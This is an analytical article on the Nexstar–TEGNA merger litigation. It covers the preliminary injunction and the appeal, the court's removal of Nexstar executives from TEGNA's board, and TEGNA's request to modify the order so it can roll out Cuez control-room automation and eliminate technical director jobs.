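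Nexstar also says it would be irrational to damage stations that cost it billions of dollars, since it will either keep them or have to sell them. This is its weakest argument, because Nexstar could make the stations less valuable to a buyer without sabotaging them. A combined newsroom in Denver could be worth more to Nexstar than two separate ones and still be nearly useless to a buyer who receives only half of it. And if Nexstar does have to sell, the stations will become its competitors, so its incentive to keep them strong is mixed at best.

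Nexstar also argued that Nunley should have deferred to the FCC, which found that the merger would serve the public and obtained promises of more local news. He replied that the FCC's order did not bind him. Nexstar complains that he never explained what was wrong with the agency's findings. A fuller answer would have made the ruling stronger, especially on the evidence about local news.

Nexstar says the states have no right to sue. A state can sue on behalf of its residents only if it has an interest separate from that of particular private parties, and DIRECTV is already in court to defend its own interest. By Nexstar's count, the plaintiff states contain only 11 of the 31 overlap markets. Nunley disagreed. He compared the suit to one that Texas and other states brought against Google over digital advertising, and concluded that higher bills and poorer local news for many residents were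 enough to let the states sue.

### The appeal

Nexstar appealed on April 21, four days after the ruling. It asked the Ninth Circuit to narrow the injunction and to rule that the states cannot obtain one. It did not ask the court to decide whether the merger is illegal, which it said it would contest at trial.

Nexstar's opening brief relies heavily on *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that bars judges from issuing injunctions broader than necessary to give complete relief to the plaintiffs before them. *CASA* applies imperfectly here because it concerned orders that protected people nationwide who had not sued, whereas DIRECTV is a plaintiff that buys programming from stations nationwide. The older rule that an injunction should burden a defendant no more than necessary still supports Nexstar.

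DIRECTV and the states replied in June that only a full block would preserve competition (Koenig, 2026, *DirecTV, AGs Tell 9th Circ. Not To Curb Nexstar-Tegna Block*). In the *DirecTV v. Nexstar Appeals Answering Brief* (2026), DIRECTV argued that Nunley had not abused his discretion and pointed to the opportunities Nexstar had been given to modify the restraining order. The appeals court reviews the breadth of an injunction for abuse of discretion, a standard that favors the plaintiffs. Even if the appeals judges would have written a narrower order, they may uphold this one unless Nunley made a legal mistake or a clear error about the facts.

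Nexstar (2026) answered in July that the plaintiffs were wrong to assume a court would ever order the sale of all of TEGNA, and that they had not shown why a narrower injunction would fail to protect the sale of individual stations. Its spokesperson said the lawsuit rested on "an outdated view of the media space" (TheWrap, *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*). DIRECTV later pointed the appeals court to Nunley's August clarification about TEGNA's board (Law360, *DirecTV Says Tegna Board Issue Proves Injunction Is Needed*), implying that Nexstar could not be trusted with a looser order.

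The outcome could determine whether TEGNA needs the judge's permission to cut jobs. Nexstar proposed two narrower versions of the injunction, which would affect control rooms very differently.

| Possible result | What the injunction would cover | Effect on the technical director cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The appeals court upholds the order | All of TEGNA | TEGNA still needs Nunley's permission. |
| It limits the separation to the overlap markets | TEGNA's big-network stations in 31 markets | TEGNA could go ahead in its other 20 markets, but would probably need permission in the 31. |
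| It limits the order to specific conduct | Carriage-fee negotiations, and the jobs of on-air staff and journalists, in 31 markets | TEGNA could probably go ahead everywhere. |
| It rules only that the states cannot sue | All of TEGNA, for DIRECTV's benefit | TEGNA still needs permission. |

Nexstar prefers the version of the injunction that is limited to conduct. It suggested that the court could forbid reductions in "on-air talent and journalists" and let technological improvements continue. Such an order probably would not protect technical directors, who do not appear on air and are not journalists in the usual sense. Producers would remain protected but could also have to run the control room.

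Three judges heard the appeal on November 17, 2026 (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*), in a hearing the court planned to stream live from Pasadena, California (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Preparing for Tuesday Nexstar Appeal Hearing*). They have no fixed deadline for a decision. News of TEGNA's request to Nunley came about two weeks after the hearing, which suggests that the company did not want to wait for the decision.

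The trial is due to begin on July 6, 2027, according to Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*. Nunley combined the DIRECTV and state cases for the injunction, but he is letting the plaintiffs pursue separate complaints at trial. If the Ninth Circuit takes as long to decide the appeal as it took to hear it, it will rule only a few weeks before the trial.

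## TEGNA's cost cuts from before the merger

TEGNA had been cutting costs for more than a year when it agreed in August 2025 to sell itself to Nexstar. In April 2026, while Nunley was considering the injunction, the two companies asked him to exempt these cuts, arguing that TEGNA had planned them alone. The injunction he issued eight days later did not exempt them. The same argument could help TEGNA with Cuez if it can show that it decided to replace its technical directors before the deal. There is good evidence of the savings program and some of early job losses in control rooms, but much less of a decision to install Cuez across the company.

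### The savings program of 2024

TEGNA began reviewing its costs in early 2024 under David Lougee, who was chief executive before Steib. That August, chief financial officer Julie Heskett told investors that TEGNA aimed to be saving $90 million to $100 million a year by the end of 2025, according to Refinitiv's transcript, *Q2 2024 Tegna Inc Earnings Call* (2024). The target was roughly 4 percent of TEGNA's operating costs, which were then about $563 million a quarter. Heskett sought the savings outside sports programming and Premion, where TEGNA expected to spend more.

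By that point TEGNA had changed its arrangements with suppliers and restructured its sales, IT and corporate management. Heskett said the company was also changing how its stations operated, and that new technology at the stations, including AI, would start to yield results in late 2025. TEGNA therefore expected the savings from technology near the end of the program.

TEGNA reached about $50 million in annualized savings by the end of 2024, according to Refinitiv's *Q4 2024 Tegna Inc Earnings Call* (2025), and about 60 percent of its target by the end of March 2025, according to Refinitiv's *Q1 2025 Tegna Inc Earnings Call* (2025). Annualized savings count a full year's pay for a job cut in December. That left $36 million to $40 million to cut in nine months, after TEGNA had added $4 million to $10 million in the previous three. In its last quarterly results before the deal, TEGNA reported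 "continued cost benefits" from the program. Nexstar later told the appeals court that TEGNA had delayed some of the cuts because of the merger, so TEGNA probably did not finish on time.

### Marketing teams and the Sacramento directors

The largest known job losses were in marketing. Lynn Beall, TEGNA's outgoing chief operating officer, told staff that the company was moving its stations' marketing into one central team. A copy of her memo that Lampstein (2024) posted on an online forum dates the announcement to November 18, 2024. Employees could apply to join the new team, and those not selected had a transition period until mid-January, according to NewscastStudio's *Tegna centralizes station marketing operations, creates regional hubs*. TEGNA created seven regional hubs and cut hundreds of local marketing jobs. Steib told investors three months later that the savings had been immediate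 and substantial.

The cuts at KXTV, TEGNA's station in Sacramento, went further. The station dismissed its whole marketing and creative team, a meteorologist, a photographer and all its directors, according to unnamed sources cited in *Tegna’s ABC10 in Sacramento Lays off Several in News and Marketing Departments*. The undated article, published by the National Academy of Arts and Sciences SF/NorCal Chapter, which runs the region's Emmy awards, mentions Beall's memo as current news. FTVLive reported in the same month as the memo that Sacramento's directors were losing their jobs, so the layoffs almost certainly date from November 2024.

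The Sacramento case is useful to TEGNA because it closely resembles what the company now wants to do everywhere and came nine months before the Nexstar deal. The two accounts agree about the directors, but both rely on anonymous sources, who may be the same people.

### The "TV station of the future"

Steib gave investors a more ambitious plan in February 2025. TEGNA had spent the quarter designing a "TV station of the future" with cloud-based technology, "AI automation" and virtual sets. It planned to test the design in two markets and expected savings across all its stations. He said TEGNA had grown by combining several station groups, whose stations still used different equipment and working methods. He also said that technology could take over many tasks, based on a review of how employees spent their time.

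Analyst Dan Kurnos asked how much of this was meant to cut expenses and how much to raise revenue. Steib answered that it could do either. A reporter who finished an eight-hour story in six hours, he said, could spend the other two on social media and digital work. If the extra time did not bring in more revenue, TEGNA would cut the cost instead. The choice would "depend sort of department by department."

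That answer weakens the argument that TEGNA had already decided to dismiss its technical directors. It had decided to automate more of the stations' work, but its chief executive still described job cuts as one of two possible results. By May 2025 the company was "progressing on plans" for the two test stations, which would also need less equipment and office space, but it had not announced that either was running.

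In July 2025, a month before the deal, Steib praised automation and AI when he announced the reorganization. He promised that no one would lose a job because of it, according to FTVLive. Each station's digital staff would join its television news team, and general managers would concentrate on revenue. Steib argued that TEGNA could produce more local news while cash flows were shrinking only if it found better ways of working. At about the same time, TEGNA announced more than 100 hours of new daily local programming across more than 50 markets, or about two hours a day for each. Its plan to add that much programming while cutting costs gave it an obvious reason to want cheaper control rooms.

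Steib's promise covered only the July reorganization. After the merger agreement, TEGNA told news employees at several stations that it would eliminate their positions at the start of 2026, according to Cord Cutters News' *More Staffing Cuts Are Coming to Local ABC, CBS, FOX, & NBC*. It is unclear whether those cuts came from the 2024 program or from later decisions.

### When TEGNA chose Cuez

TEGNA has not said publicly when it decided to use Cuez. Steib and Heskett did not name the system in their prepared remarks to investors in August 2024, February 2025 or May 2025. Heskett did list technology "to run our stations better" among the cost-cutting measures, so newscast automation would fit the program. The potential savings would fit too, since the technical directors' estimated wages equal about a quarter of the savings TEGNA still needed in spring 2025.

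The evidence that TEGNA adopted Cuez before the merger is weak. Neither FTVLive's November 2024 report nor Macek's May 2025 article establishes that TEGNA had bought it. Cord Cutters News reported that TEGNA was already using it, but relied on a Reddit post. KENS's use of Cuez became public only in July 2026, after Nexstar had bought TEGNA.

TEGNA probably had Cuez or something very like it at a few stations before August 2025. It is much less certain that TEGNA had also decided to install the system everywhere and cut nearly 180 jobs, since it was still planning its two test stations at that time. TEGNA could settle this with a dated contract, a board paper or a 2025 budget listing the positions. A contract for all 64 stations from before the deal would be strong evidence of that decision, but a contract for five would mainly show that TEGNA had started an experiment.

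### What Nexstar and TEGNA asked the court to allow

Nexstar described TEGNA's 2024 cost-cutting program to Nunley in a March 31, 2026, filing about the temporary restraining order. According to TheWrap's *Nexstar Says It Can’t Fully Comply With Tegna Merger’s Temporary Restraining Order*, the filing called the program a plan to eliminate positions, consolidate the operations and management of stations, and develop technologies such as AI automation. This broadly matches what Heskett and Steib told investors at the time, before the lawsuit.

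Nexstar said it was "unclear" whether the order required TEGNA to make the reductions or prohibited them. It also raised the possibility that TEGNA would have to restore staffing to its 2025 peak. The complaint had some basis, since TEGNA was already shrinking when the court told it to operate as before.

The filing proposed nine changes or clarifications. One covered "Employee Compensation and Workforce Decisions", as TV Technology's *Nexstar Says Pausing Tegna Merger Creates `Impossible’ Challenges* also reported. That change would have let TEGNA proceed with "pre-existing, ordinary-course compensation and workforce actions". Nexstar's examples were merit raises and other payroll matters, so a judge could have granted the change without realizing it might also permit layoffs.

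On April 9, two days after the injunction hearing, the companies explicitly asked Nunley to exclude TEGNA's planned cost reductions from any injunction. They argued that TEGNA had "formulated and decided to pursue these initiatives as a stand-alone entity", according to MLex's *Nexstar, Tegna urge court to allow cost-saving measures planned before merger* (2026). MLex, a news service that covers regulation, does not name the initiatives, so it is unclear whether they included Cuez.

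On April 10, Nunley extended the restraining order for a week and relaxed it. According to The Desk, Nexstar could now make ordinary debt payments, help pay TEGNA's salaries and expenses, and reappoint TEGNA executives, many of whom had been dismissed after the purchase. The Desk reported no exemption for the cost cuts, and the April 17 injunction did not contain one. It is unclear whether Nunley rejected the argument or did not consider it.

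Nexstar took the complaint to the appeals court on May 20 and asked for a hearing in August. It said TEGNA could not make cost cuts that TEGNA itself had found necessary, according to Reuters' *Nexstar says it is losing millions as it seeks quick review* (2026). Nexstar also said the injunction was costing it "unrecoverable lost operational efficiencies exceeding tens of millions of dollars", according to TV Technology's *Nexstar to 9th Circuit*.

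Most of that sum probably has little to do with TEGNA's own plans. Nexstar expected the merger to save $300 million a year, or $25 million a month once the savings were fully in place. The unfinished part of TEGNA's program, as it stood in March 2025, would save a little over $3 million a month. The merger savings are lost because the injunction keeps the companies apart, as it is meant to. Only the loss of TEGNA's own savings supports an exemption for cuts it planned alone.

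### Whether it matters who planned the cuts

TEGNA has a good argument that the merger did not cause the cuts it had already planned. Suppose it decided in June 2025 to cut 12 control-room jobs in Phoenix by December. It would have cut those jobs even if Nexstar had never made an offer. If the judge makes TEGNA keep them, the company will have more staff and higher costs than it would have had without the merger. If a court later ordered a sale, the buyer would take on those extra costs.

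Steib's comments to investors support the distinction. In May 2025 he said that mergers between station groups save money by removing duplicate management and back-office work in cities where one owner has several stations. Automation doesn't require a second station, so TEGNA could install Cuez in San Antonio and dismiss the technical directors there no matter who owned the company.

But the injunction also has to keep a sale possible, and for that purpose a cut's effect matters more than its origin. A buyer in 2027 would find the same control room jobs vacant whether TEGNA had planned the dismissals in 2024 or Nexstar had ordered them in 2026. If the technical directors stay until the trial, the buyer can keep them or replace them with Cuez, but if they have already left, only using Cuez is easy. Waiting the seven months until the trial would cost TEGNA about $5 million to $6 million in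 wages, and more if the judgment took longer.

The balance would be different for other parts of the program. Steib told investors that TEGNA would leave its headquarters in Tysons Corner, Virginia, because the offices were larger and nicer than it needed. He and Heskett were also reviewing every supplier contract. A buyer would be unlikely to object to lower rent. The marketing hubs are a mixed case, since a buyer of the whole company would get them but a buyer of one station would have to build a marketing team from scratch. An exemption for everything TEGNA had planned before the merger would have treated all of these cuts alike. Nunley could reasonably refuse such an exemption and still allow particular cuts, and a request about one system gives him a more specific proposal to judge.

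TEGNA was in no danger of failing before the deal. Nexstar has since warned that TEGNA might not survive until the case ends, which would count in favor of an exemption. In 2024, TEGNA earned $931 million before interest, taxes and some other costs, and returned $356 million to shareholders. It had $757 million in cash at the end of June 2025, though it redeemed $250 million of bonds two days later. At the time, its executives presented the savings program as a way to improve profits and adapt to a shrinking business.

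TEGNA's financial position may have worsened since, and the merger could be part of the reason. In its March 31 filing, Nexstar asked for permission to make loans between the companies so that TEGNA could get working capital. If TEGNA now needs Nexstar's money to pay routine bills, the pressure to cut jobs in 2026 comes partly from the purchase, even if the plan for the cuts predates it.

The delay also complicates both sides' cases. If TEGNA put off some cuts because of the deal, it can argue that it would already have eliminated those jobs without the merger. The plaintiffs can reply that the companies chose to wait and then to complete the merger the day after the states sued, knowing that a court might stop them from changing anything.

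The plaintiffs' direct response to the April request is not publicly known, but they raised a relevant objection that summer, after the injunction. They had learned that a TEGNA board that included Nexstar executives had been appointing officers and approving TEGNA's budgets, and they told the defendants that this raised serious concerns about compliance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The objection weakens any claim that TEGNA is still carrying out its own plan. Lougee and Steib, who led the company when it made the plan, have both left, and a budget that drops the technical directors looks less like TEGNA's own decision if Nexstar executives approved it.

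## The August 2026 ruling on who may govern TEGNA

Nexstar's executives approved a TEGNA budget and chose TEGNA's chief executive while the court was keeping the two companies apart. For months, every member of TEGNA's board was a current or former Nexstar executive. Judge Nunley ended the arrangement on August 6, 2026, in a 15-page ruling (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order*, 2026). He did not mention Cuez or automation, but the ruling affects who can decide to replace the technical directors.

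### How Nexstar's executives came to sit on the board

Before the merger, TEGNA's board consisted of nine independent directors and the company's chief executive, according to the plaintiff states and DIRECTV. Nexstar announced at the time that the board had unanimously approved the sale at $22 a share. On March 20, 2026, TEGNA disclosed in a securities filing that its directors were now three Nexstar officials: chief executive Perry Sook, chief financial officer Lee Ann Gliha, and Rachel Morgan, then general counsel.

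When Nunley let Nexstar reappoint TEGNA's dismissed executives in April, The Desk (2026) could not tell whether Nexstar planned to give TEGNA a separate chief executive. Nexstar would not comment when NPR asked who was running TEGNA, according to Michigan Public.

On May 7, Sook told investors that TEGNA's board consisted of Nexstar executives and had to approve financial transactions above a certain size. He said that TEGNA's managers reported to this board, that Nexstar could talk to them, and that the courts had approved all of this. Bloomberg then reported, based on interviews with employees of both companies, that the remaining TEGNA managers had only "limited roles" and that Nexstar had to make decisions for the stations.

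DIRECTV and the states wrote to the companies on May 22 to ask how they were complying with the injunction. They waited three weeks for the directors' names. Sook and Gliha were still on the board, along with three new directors: Michael Biard, Nexstar's president and chief operating officer; Elizabeth Ryder, its new general counsel; and Timothy Busch, a former president of Nexstar's broadcasting division who now worked for the company as a consultant. The plaintiffs asked the Nexstar executives to resign. Nexstar refused, and after several more letters and a meeting, the plaintiffs went to the judge on July 22.

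Paolini took over as TEGNA's chief executive on June 1, during this correspondence. Nexstar told the court that the board had selected him, ratified his choice of other officers and approved pay packages for most of them. Paolini had run Fox's two Washington stations for more than a decade and had managed sales at nine other local stations, none of them Nexstar's, according to Nexstar and TEGNA's *Defendants' Second Status Report on Actions to Ensure Compliance* (2026).

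Rao, a technology executive, was the first officer to join his leadership team. According to TEGNA, Rao said that combining its broadcast, digital and product teams would let it adopt new tools "quickly and at scale." Marc Sher became general counsel in June, so Rao's appointment probably came that month or earlier, when Nexstar's executives still had to approve such appointments. This is not evidence that they approved Cuez, and no public document connects the board to the system.

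### Officers and directors

A company's officers, such as its chief executive and chief financial officer, manage it day to day. The directors supervise them, approve the budget and can replace the chief executive. Nexstar's main defense depended on this distinction.

The April injunction let Nexstar take steps "necessary to establish a functional governance structure for TEGNA," including appointing officers, but those officers could not be current Nexstar employees or people who had worked for Nexstar in the previous six months. The restriction did not mention directors. Nexstar argued that Nunley would have mentioned them if he had meant the restriction to cover them, because other parts of the injunction listed officers and directors separately.

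The argument is a reasonable reading of that one sentence, but it has an odd result when the injunction is read as a whole. Gliha could not have become TEGNA's chief financial officer, because she held the same job at Nexstar, yet she could have sat on the board that approved the TEGNA finance department's budget.

Nunley held that an injunction "must be read in light of [its] purpose," which was to keep TEGNA independent. He called Nexstar's reading "hyper-technical" and "entirely disingenuous." The sentence mentioned only officers because Nexstar had asked for permission to appoint officers, and the judge had used its wording. The limit on Nexstar employees came from DIRECTV, which had asked for it before the April hearing, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *With TRO Hearing Tuesday, DirecTV Chimes In On TEGNA Sale*.

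The injunction also forbids Nexstar to influence TEGNA's management or see its competitively sensitive information. Nexstar said its directors were doing only what the injunction allowed. But it had admitted that the directors received updates from TEGNA's managers and had approved a revised 2026 budget based on a forecast from TEGNA's finance staff. Nexstar would not tell the plaintiffs whether the directors had seen the forecast itself. A forecast of carriage fees, for example, could have shown Nexstar what TEGNA expected DIRECTV to pay.

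If the directors had not seen the forecast, Nexstar still faced the plaintiffs' argument that a board which approves budgets without understanding them is not a real board, and so does not follow TEGNA's "pre-closing practices." Nunley found this persuasive and noted that Nexstar had not answered it. Nexstar had also argued that it should keep a majority on the board for the "ability to divert course if needed." In saying so, it came close to conceding that the board could influence management.

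Nexstar had offered a compromise in June under which the four current executives would step aside and let Busch decide any matter that went beyond what the injunction allowed. Nexstar called Busch independent, but he was a former Nexstar president and recent consultant, so the offer would have done little to reassure the plaintiffs. Nexstar said that no such matter had come up, even though the board had already approved the revised budget. Nunley did not rule on the offer because he had decided that none of the five could serve.

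Because the injunction was enough to decide the dispute, he also left open whether section 8 of the Clayton Act, which forbids the same person to serve as a director of competing companies, applied to the board.

### Securities law and Nexstar's debts

Nexstar made a more practical argument, that Sook and Gliha needed to keep their seats on the board to correct any weakness in TEGNA's controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports, and false certifications can bring criminal penalties. Nexstar's accounts include TEGNA's because it owns the company, so Sook and Gliha must certify figures from a business they are not allowed to run. Nexstar said they could not delegate that duty.

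Their worry was understandable, but the plaintiffs suggested another solution, called sub-certifications. Lower-level managers and finance staff confirm the figures they are responsible for, and the top executives rely on those statements when they sign. Nexstar called this irresponsible, but Nunley found that the company had not identified any rule requiring a parent company's executives to join a subsidiary's board. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the certification rules, adopted them, it said it was not requiring any particular procedure. Nexstar's own expert described board seats as only one way to carry out the duty.

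Nunley dismissed the remaining evidence, statements by Sook and Gliha, as self-serving and unsupported. The argument also did not apply to Biard, Ryder and Busch, who had no reports to certify. The plaintiffs had offered a survey in which only four of 161 companies had their chief financial officer on the board, but Nunley declined to rely on it because he could not tell whether those companies were comparable.

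The debt agreements raised a similar issue. Nexstar took on $5 billion in debt to buy TEGNA, according to Michigan Public. The loan terms bind the combined company, so an action by TEGNA could put Nexstar in breach. Nexstar argued that Sook and Gliha had to assess and approve any TEGNA decision that affected those terms.

Nunley spent less time on this argument, although it may have been Nexstar's best. The injunction allowed Nexstar to meet its obligations to lenders, but only through involvement "narrowly tailored" to that purpose, and he ruled that seats on the board went too far. That seems right, because TEGNA's managers could check a proposed loan against the lenders' terms, or ask Nexstar about it, without giving Nexstar's chief financial officer a vote on their whole budget.

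The final order was stricter than the plaintiffs had requested. They wanted to exclude current Nexstar personnel and those who had left recently. Nunley barred all "current and former" Nexstar officers, employees, directors and consultants from the board, with no time limit, and required Nexstar to ask him before appointing anyone else with a material relationship to it.

### The judge's rebuke

Nunley was at least as angry that nobody had told him about the board. He wrote that he had learned only from the plaintiffs' motion that three Nexstar officials had joined the board on the day he received the request for a restraining order. The companies had not mentioned this in their arguments about the order, their compliance report, their request to modify the order or at the April hearing. Sook had then told investors that the courts had approved the arrangement.

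Nunley found that the defendants had failed to comply with rule 3.3 of California's rules of professional conduct, which requires lawyers to be candid with the court. The judge called their conduct "brazen" and admonished them. TEGNA had announced the first three appointments in its March 20 securities filing, but lawyers' duty of candor to the court is separate from public disclosure.

The judge imposed no fine with the admonishment, which is a formal reprimand. He did not know when the later directors had joined, but he wrote that if they joined after he issued the restraining order, their appointments directly violated it. By clarifying the injunction, he also made a repeat easier to punish, because the parties now have fair warning of what could count as contempt of court, which can bring fines.

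The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Wins Federal Court Decision Over Nexstar "Brazenly" Violating Merger Order* (2026) uses the judge's word a little loosely. The judge did find a violation, but he used "brazen" to describe the companies' silence in court and their public claim to have his approval. Nexstar said it would comply with the ruling, according to The Desk's *Judge says Nexstar can't appoint its executives to TEGNA's Board of Directors* (2026).

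### A new board and a special master

In their first status report, a week later, the companies said they "take seriously the concerns" about compliance (Jacobson, 2026, *Nexstar Attorneys Offer California Court A TEGNA Board Update*). Gliha stayed on as the last director until replacements were ready. On August 24 she appointed three directors and resigned.

The new directors are Paolini, Eugene Davis and Bruce Levy. Davis runs a consulting firm and has sat on the boards of several station owners, including Media General, whose board he left more than five years before Nexstar bought the company. Levy spent nearly four decades as an investment banker for media and telecommunications companies and retired in 2025. Sher, who has worked at TEGNA for 13 years, is the board's secretary and has no vote.

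None of the four has worked for Nexstar, so the board meets the judge's test. It is still much smaller than the one TEGNA had before the merger, and a Nexstar executive formally appointed its members. Paolini holds one of the three votes, so both outside directors would have to oppose him to block a plan he supported.

Nunley also ordered the companies to give the plaintiffs documents every month until the case ends. These include the minutes of TEGNA's board meetings, the financial and operational reports the board receives, any change of director or officer, and material changes to TEGNA's budgets, forecasts and strategic operating plans. The companies delivered the first set on August 17.

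The plaintiffs had asked for more than Nunley ordered. They wanted a record of every communication between the two companies' senior managers, or a sworn statement that there had been none. Nexstar had already offered to provide most of what Nunley ordered. The documents should show a formal decision by TEGNA's board, but they might not record a phone call between executives.

A special master, someone a judge appoints to supervise compliance with court orders, may help fill that gap. The plaintiffs suggested one in early July, and Nexstar objected to a master who would monitor compliance. The plaintiffs then dropped the idea because they thought Nexstar would use it to cause delay, while Nexstar asked for a master in its reply to their motion. Nunley told the two sides to propose someone together or agree on another procedure.

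The parties agreed on Charles J. Stevens as special master, but not on all the terms of his job. Nunley had appointed him by August 28, according to MLex's *Nexstar, Tegna get special master to review compliance with preliminary US injunction* (2026). Stevens oversees compliance with the injunction, handles disputes over documents and reports to Nunley each month, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge appoints special master to police Nexstar-Tegna injunction* (2026). As reasons for the appointment, Nunley cited the defendants' conduct, the fast trial schedule and his district's long-standing "judicial emergency," meaning it has too few judges for its cases.

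### Whose decision the automation is

The fight over the board makes it easier to see who was in charge of TEGNA at each known stage of its automation.

| Period | TEGNA's directors | Chief executive | Known signs of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger closed | Independent directors and the chief executive | David Lougee, then Mike Steib | Five stations tell their directors that their jobs are going (2024). TEGNA plans two test stations (2025). |
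| March to August 2026 | Current and former Nexstar executives | Unclear in April; Paolini from June 1 | A producer's use of Cuez at KENS becomes public (July). |
| Since August 24, 2026 | Paolini, Davis and Levy | Paolini | Paolini reportedly discusses Cuez in Knoxville (October). TEGNA's request to the court becomes public (December). |

The dates mostly help TEGNA. It began automating control rooms before Nexstar owned it, and news of its court request came more than three months after Nexstar's executives left the board. If Davis and Levy reviewed and approved the plan, TEGNA could fairly call it an independent decision.

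Nunley's August ruling ended Nexstar's control of the board but did not cancel the revised budget or remove Paolini. If that budget assumed savings from cutting technical directors' jobs, the new board may have inherited the plan from Nexstar. If the savings first appeared in a budget after August, TEGNA's case is much stronger. Nobody outside the case can tell, because neither budget is public. DIRECTV and the states may know, because they receive the minutes and any material budget changes.

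Independent directors might also want the cuts, as Nexstar would, because Nexstar owns all of TEGNA and any money TEGNA saves improves Nexstar's results.

The board dispute also shows the risk of making changes without asking the court first. At the April hearing, Nunley had told the companies to come to him if they needed more authority to keep TEGNA operating. Nexstar did not ask about directors, and it ended up with a public rebuke, monthly disclosures and a special master. Cutting jobs without asking would have been especially risky, because DIRECTV had already urged Nunley in the spring to keep any authority to shrink TEGNA's workforce narrow, arguing that staffing was "central to its on-going viability as an independent competitor."

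## The request to modify the injunction

This time TEGNA asked the court first. By December 2, 2026, it had filed a request in *In re Nexstar-TEGNA Merger Litigation*, the combined case before Nunley, to change the April injunction so that it could keep deploying Cuez. The terms of the request reported here come secondhand from Editor & Publisher's summary of an article by Matthew Keys, the founder of The Desk.

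Much that the judge will want to know is unclear, including the day TEGNA filed, which stations would lose technical directors, the timetable and how much TEGNA says it would save. It is also unclear whether the people who lose their jobs would get severance pay, retraining or first claim on the content production roles TEGNA would create.

The number of new roles could greatly affect how many jobs and how much money the plan cuts. If TEGNA created 60 jobs at the technical directors' estimated pay, its stations would employ about 120 fewer people, and the yearly savings in wages would fall from $9–10 million to $6–7 million. If it created ten, the new roles would offset few of the cuts.

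Editor & Publisher attributes the request to TEGNA alone, whereas Nexstar and TEGNA together made the April request to exempt TEGNA's cost cuts. Editor & Publisher may have left out Nexstar for brevity, since both companies are defendants in the case. But if TEGNA's own managers and lawyers prepared the motion, that would help show that the plan is TEGNA's rather than Nexstar's.

### Whether the order forbids the software, the layoffs or both

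Station groups routinely buy new production systems. The injunction bans integration with Nexstar, and Cuez connects TEGNA's control rooms to TEGNA's own rundowns. The ban would apply if the two companies shared the system, for example if a Nexstar engineer maintained the stored commands for TEGNA's Denver station, but there is no public sign of that.

The clause on staffing makes the layoffs more clearly a problem than the new equipment. If TEGNA's station in Toledo, Ohio, installed Cuez in January, trained its three technical directors to run it and kept all three, the plaintiffs would struggle to show that the station had broken the order. If the station then dismissed the three in February and had its producers run Cuez instead, its staffing would be lower than before the merger, which the clause seems to forbid.

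TEGNA could probably install Cuez without the court's permission if it kept the staff, but it would lose most of the savings because it would be paying for both the software and the employees Cuez is supposed to replace.

This also helps to explain why TEGNA needs permission for a system it already uses. The injunction was three months old in July, when FTVLive drew attention to the producer directing newscasts at KENS. It is unclear whether KENS made that change before or after the merger closed. If it was before, the change is part of the "pre-closing practices" that TEGNA must follow. If it was after, and KENS lost technical directors as a result, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody went to the judge then.

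TEGNA could instead have asked Nunley to clarify that the injunction already allows the rollout. The plaintiffs asked for a clarification about TEGNA's board and won. By asking for a modification, TEGNA accepts, at least for the purposes of the motion, that the order as written may prohibit the rollout. Lawyers often ask for both in case one fails, and TEGNA's may have done so.

### The test for changing an injunction

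Nunley has discretion to modify his own injunction, but the case law limits it in three ways.

The party seeking the change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly since the judge issued the order, under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Sharp v. Weston* (2000). Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a party ordinarily cannot rely on events that it expected when the court made the order, and the modification must suit the new circumstances. *Rufo* concerned a court-approved settlement, so it applies to a preliminary injunction only by analogy.

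The change must also fit the purpose of the order. In *Chrysler v. United States* (1942), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court asked whether a modification would serve or defeat the basic purpose of the original decree. Nunley applied similar reasoning in his August ruling on the board.

The third limit comes from Nexstar's appeal. An appeal normally moves the disputed questions to the higher court so that two courts are not deciding them at once. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a trial judge modify an injunction during an appeal, but the Ninth Circuit reads this exception narrowly. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Southwest Marine* (2001), it said that the judge may act to preserve the status quo but may not materially alter the case on appeal. It still upheld practical changes to a shipyard's pollution controls because they left the main questions in the appeal unchanged.

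Both sides took positions on TEGNA's workforce in the spring, and those positions show some of the arguments they can make now. The other arguments below come from applying the law to the known facts, and neither side is known to have made them about Cuez.

### Whether anything has changed since April

The most obvious change TEGNA can point to is its new board, in place since August, as Jacobson reported in *Nexstar Confirms New TEGNA Board, Court Filing Confirms* (2026). When Nunley issued the injunction in April, he had good reason to fear that any decision to dismiss TEGNA's staff would really be Nexstar's. TEGNA can now say that its own directors supervise its managers and that a special master watches for interference.

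The plaintiffs would have a strong argument that the new board only brings TEGNA into compliance with the injunction, because Nunley held that the order had prohibited the old board from the start. Granting the request would reward the defendants for ending a violation that had lasted months.

The length of the case may be a stronger argument for TEGNA. The docket numbers in the August ruling show that the court set the trial schedule after it issued the injunction, so in April nobody could be sure the separation would last until at least July 2027. A company can fairly easily put off replacing its control rooms for three months, but 15 months is a long time in a shrinking business. Still, a preliminary injunction lasts until trial unless a court ends it sooner, and Nunley has described this trial schedule as "expedited."

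TEGNA could also point to how the order has worked in practice. Bloomberg Law's *Nexstar Merger Fight Leaves Largest US TV Station Owner in Limbo* (2026) reported that in early May, TEGNA's business plans and staffing decisions were on pause and managers were unsure what to do. The injunction requires TEGNA to operate in the ordinary course of business, which it cannot do if it cannot make staffing decisions. But the article appeared three weeks after the injunction and before Paolini arrived, so TEGNA would need evidence that these problems have continued under managers who know what the order requires.

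The plaintiffs' strongest argument here is that the companies anticipated the problem. Before Nunley issued the injunction, the companies asked him to exempt TEGNA's planned cost cuts, but the injunction contains no such exemption. Under the reasoning in *Rufo*, a problem that TEGNA described to the judge in April is hardly a new circumstance in December. The district's local rules also require anyone who makes a similar request again to explain what is different.

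TEGNA might reply that Nunley never ruled on Cuez. The April request covered a whole program of savings, while this one covers a single system and a single occupation. That distinction is fair, but it clarifies the request without adding new facts. Based on what is publicly known, the plaintiffs have the stronger argument on this part of the test. New financial evidence could change that, for instance if TEGNA's advertising revenue had fallen well below the forecast behind its revised 2026 budget.

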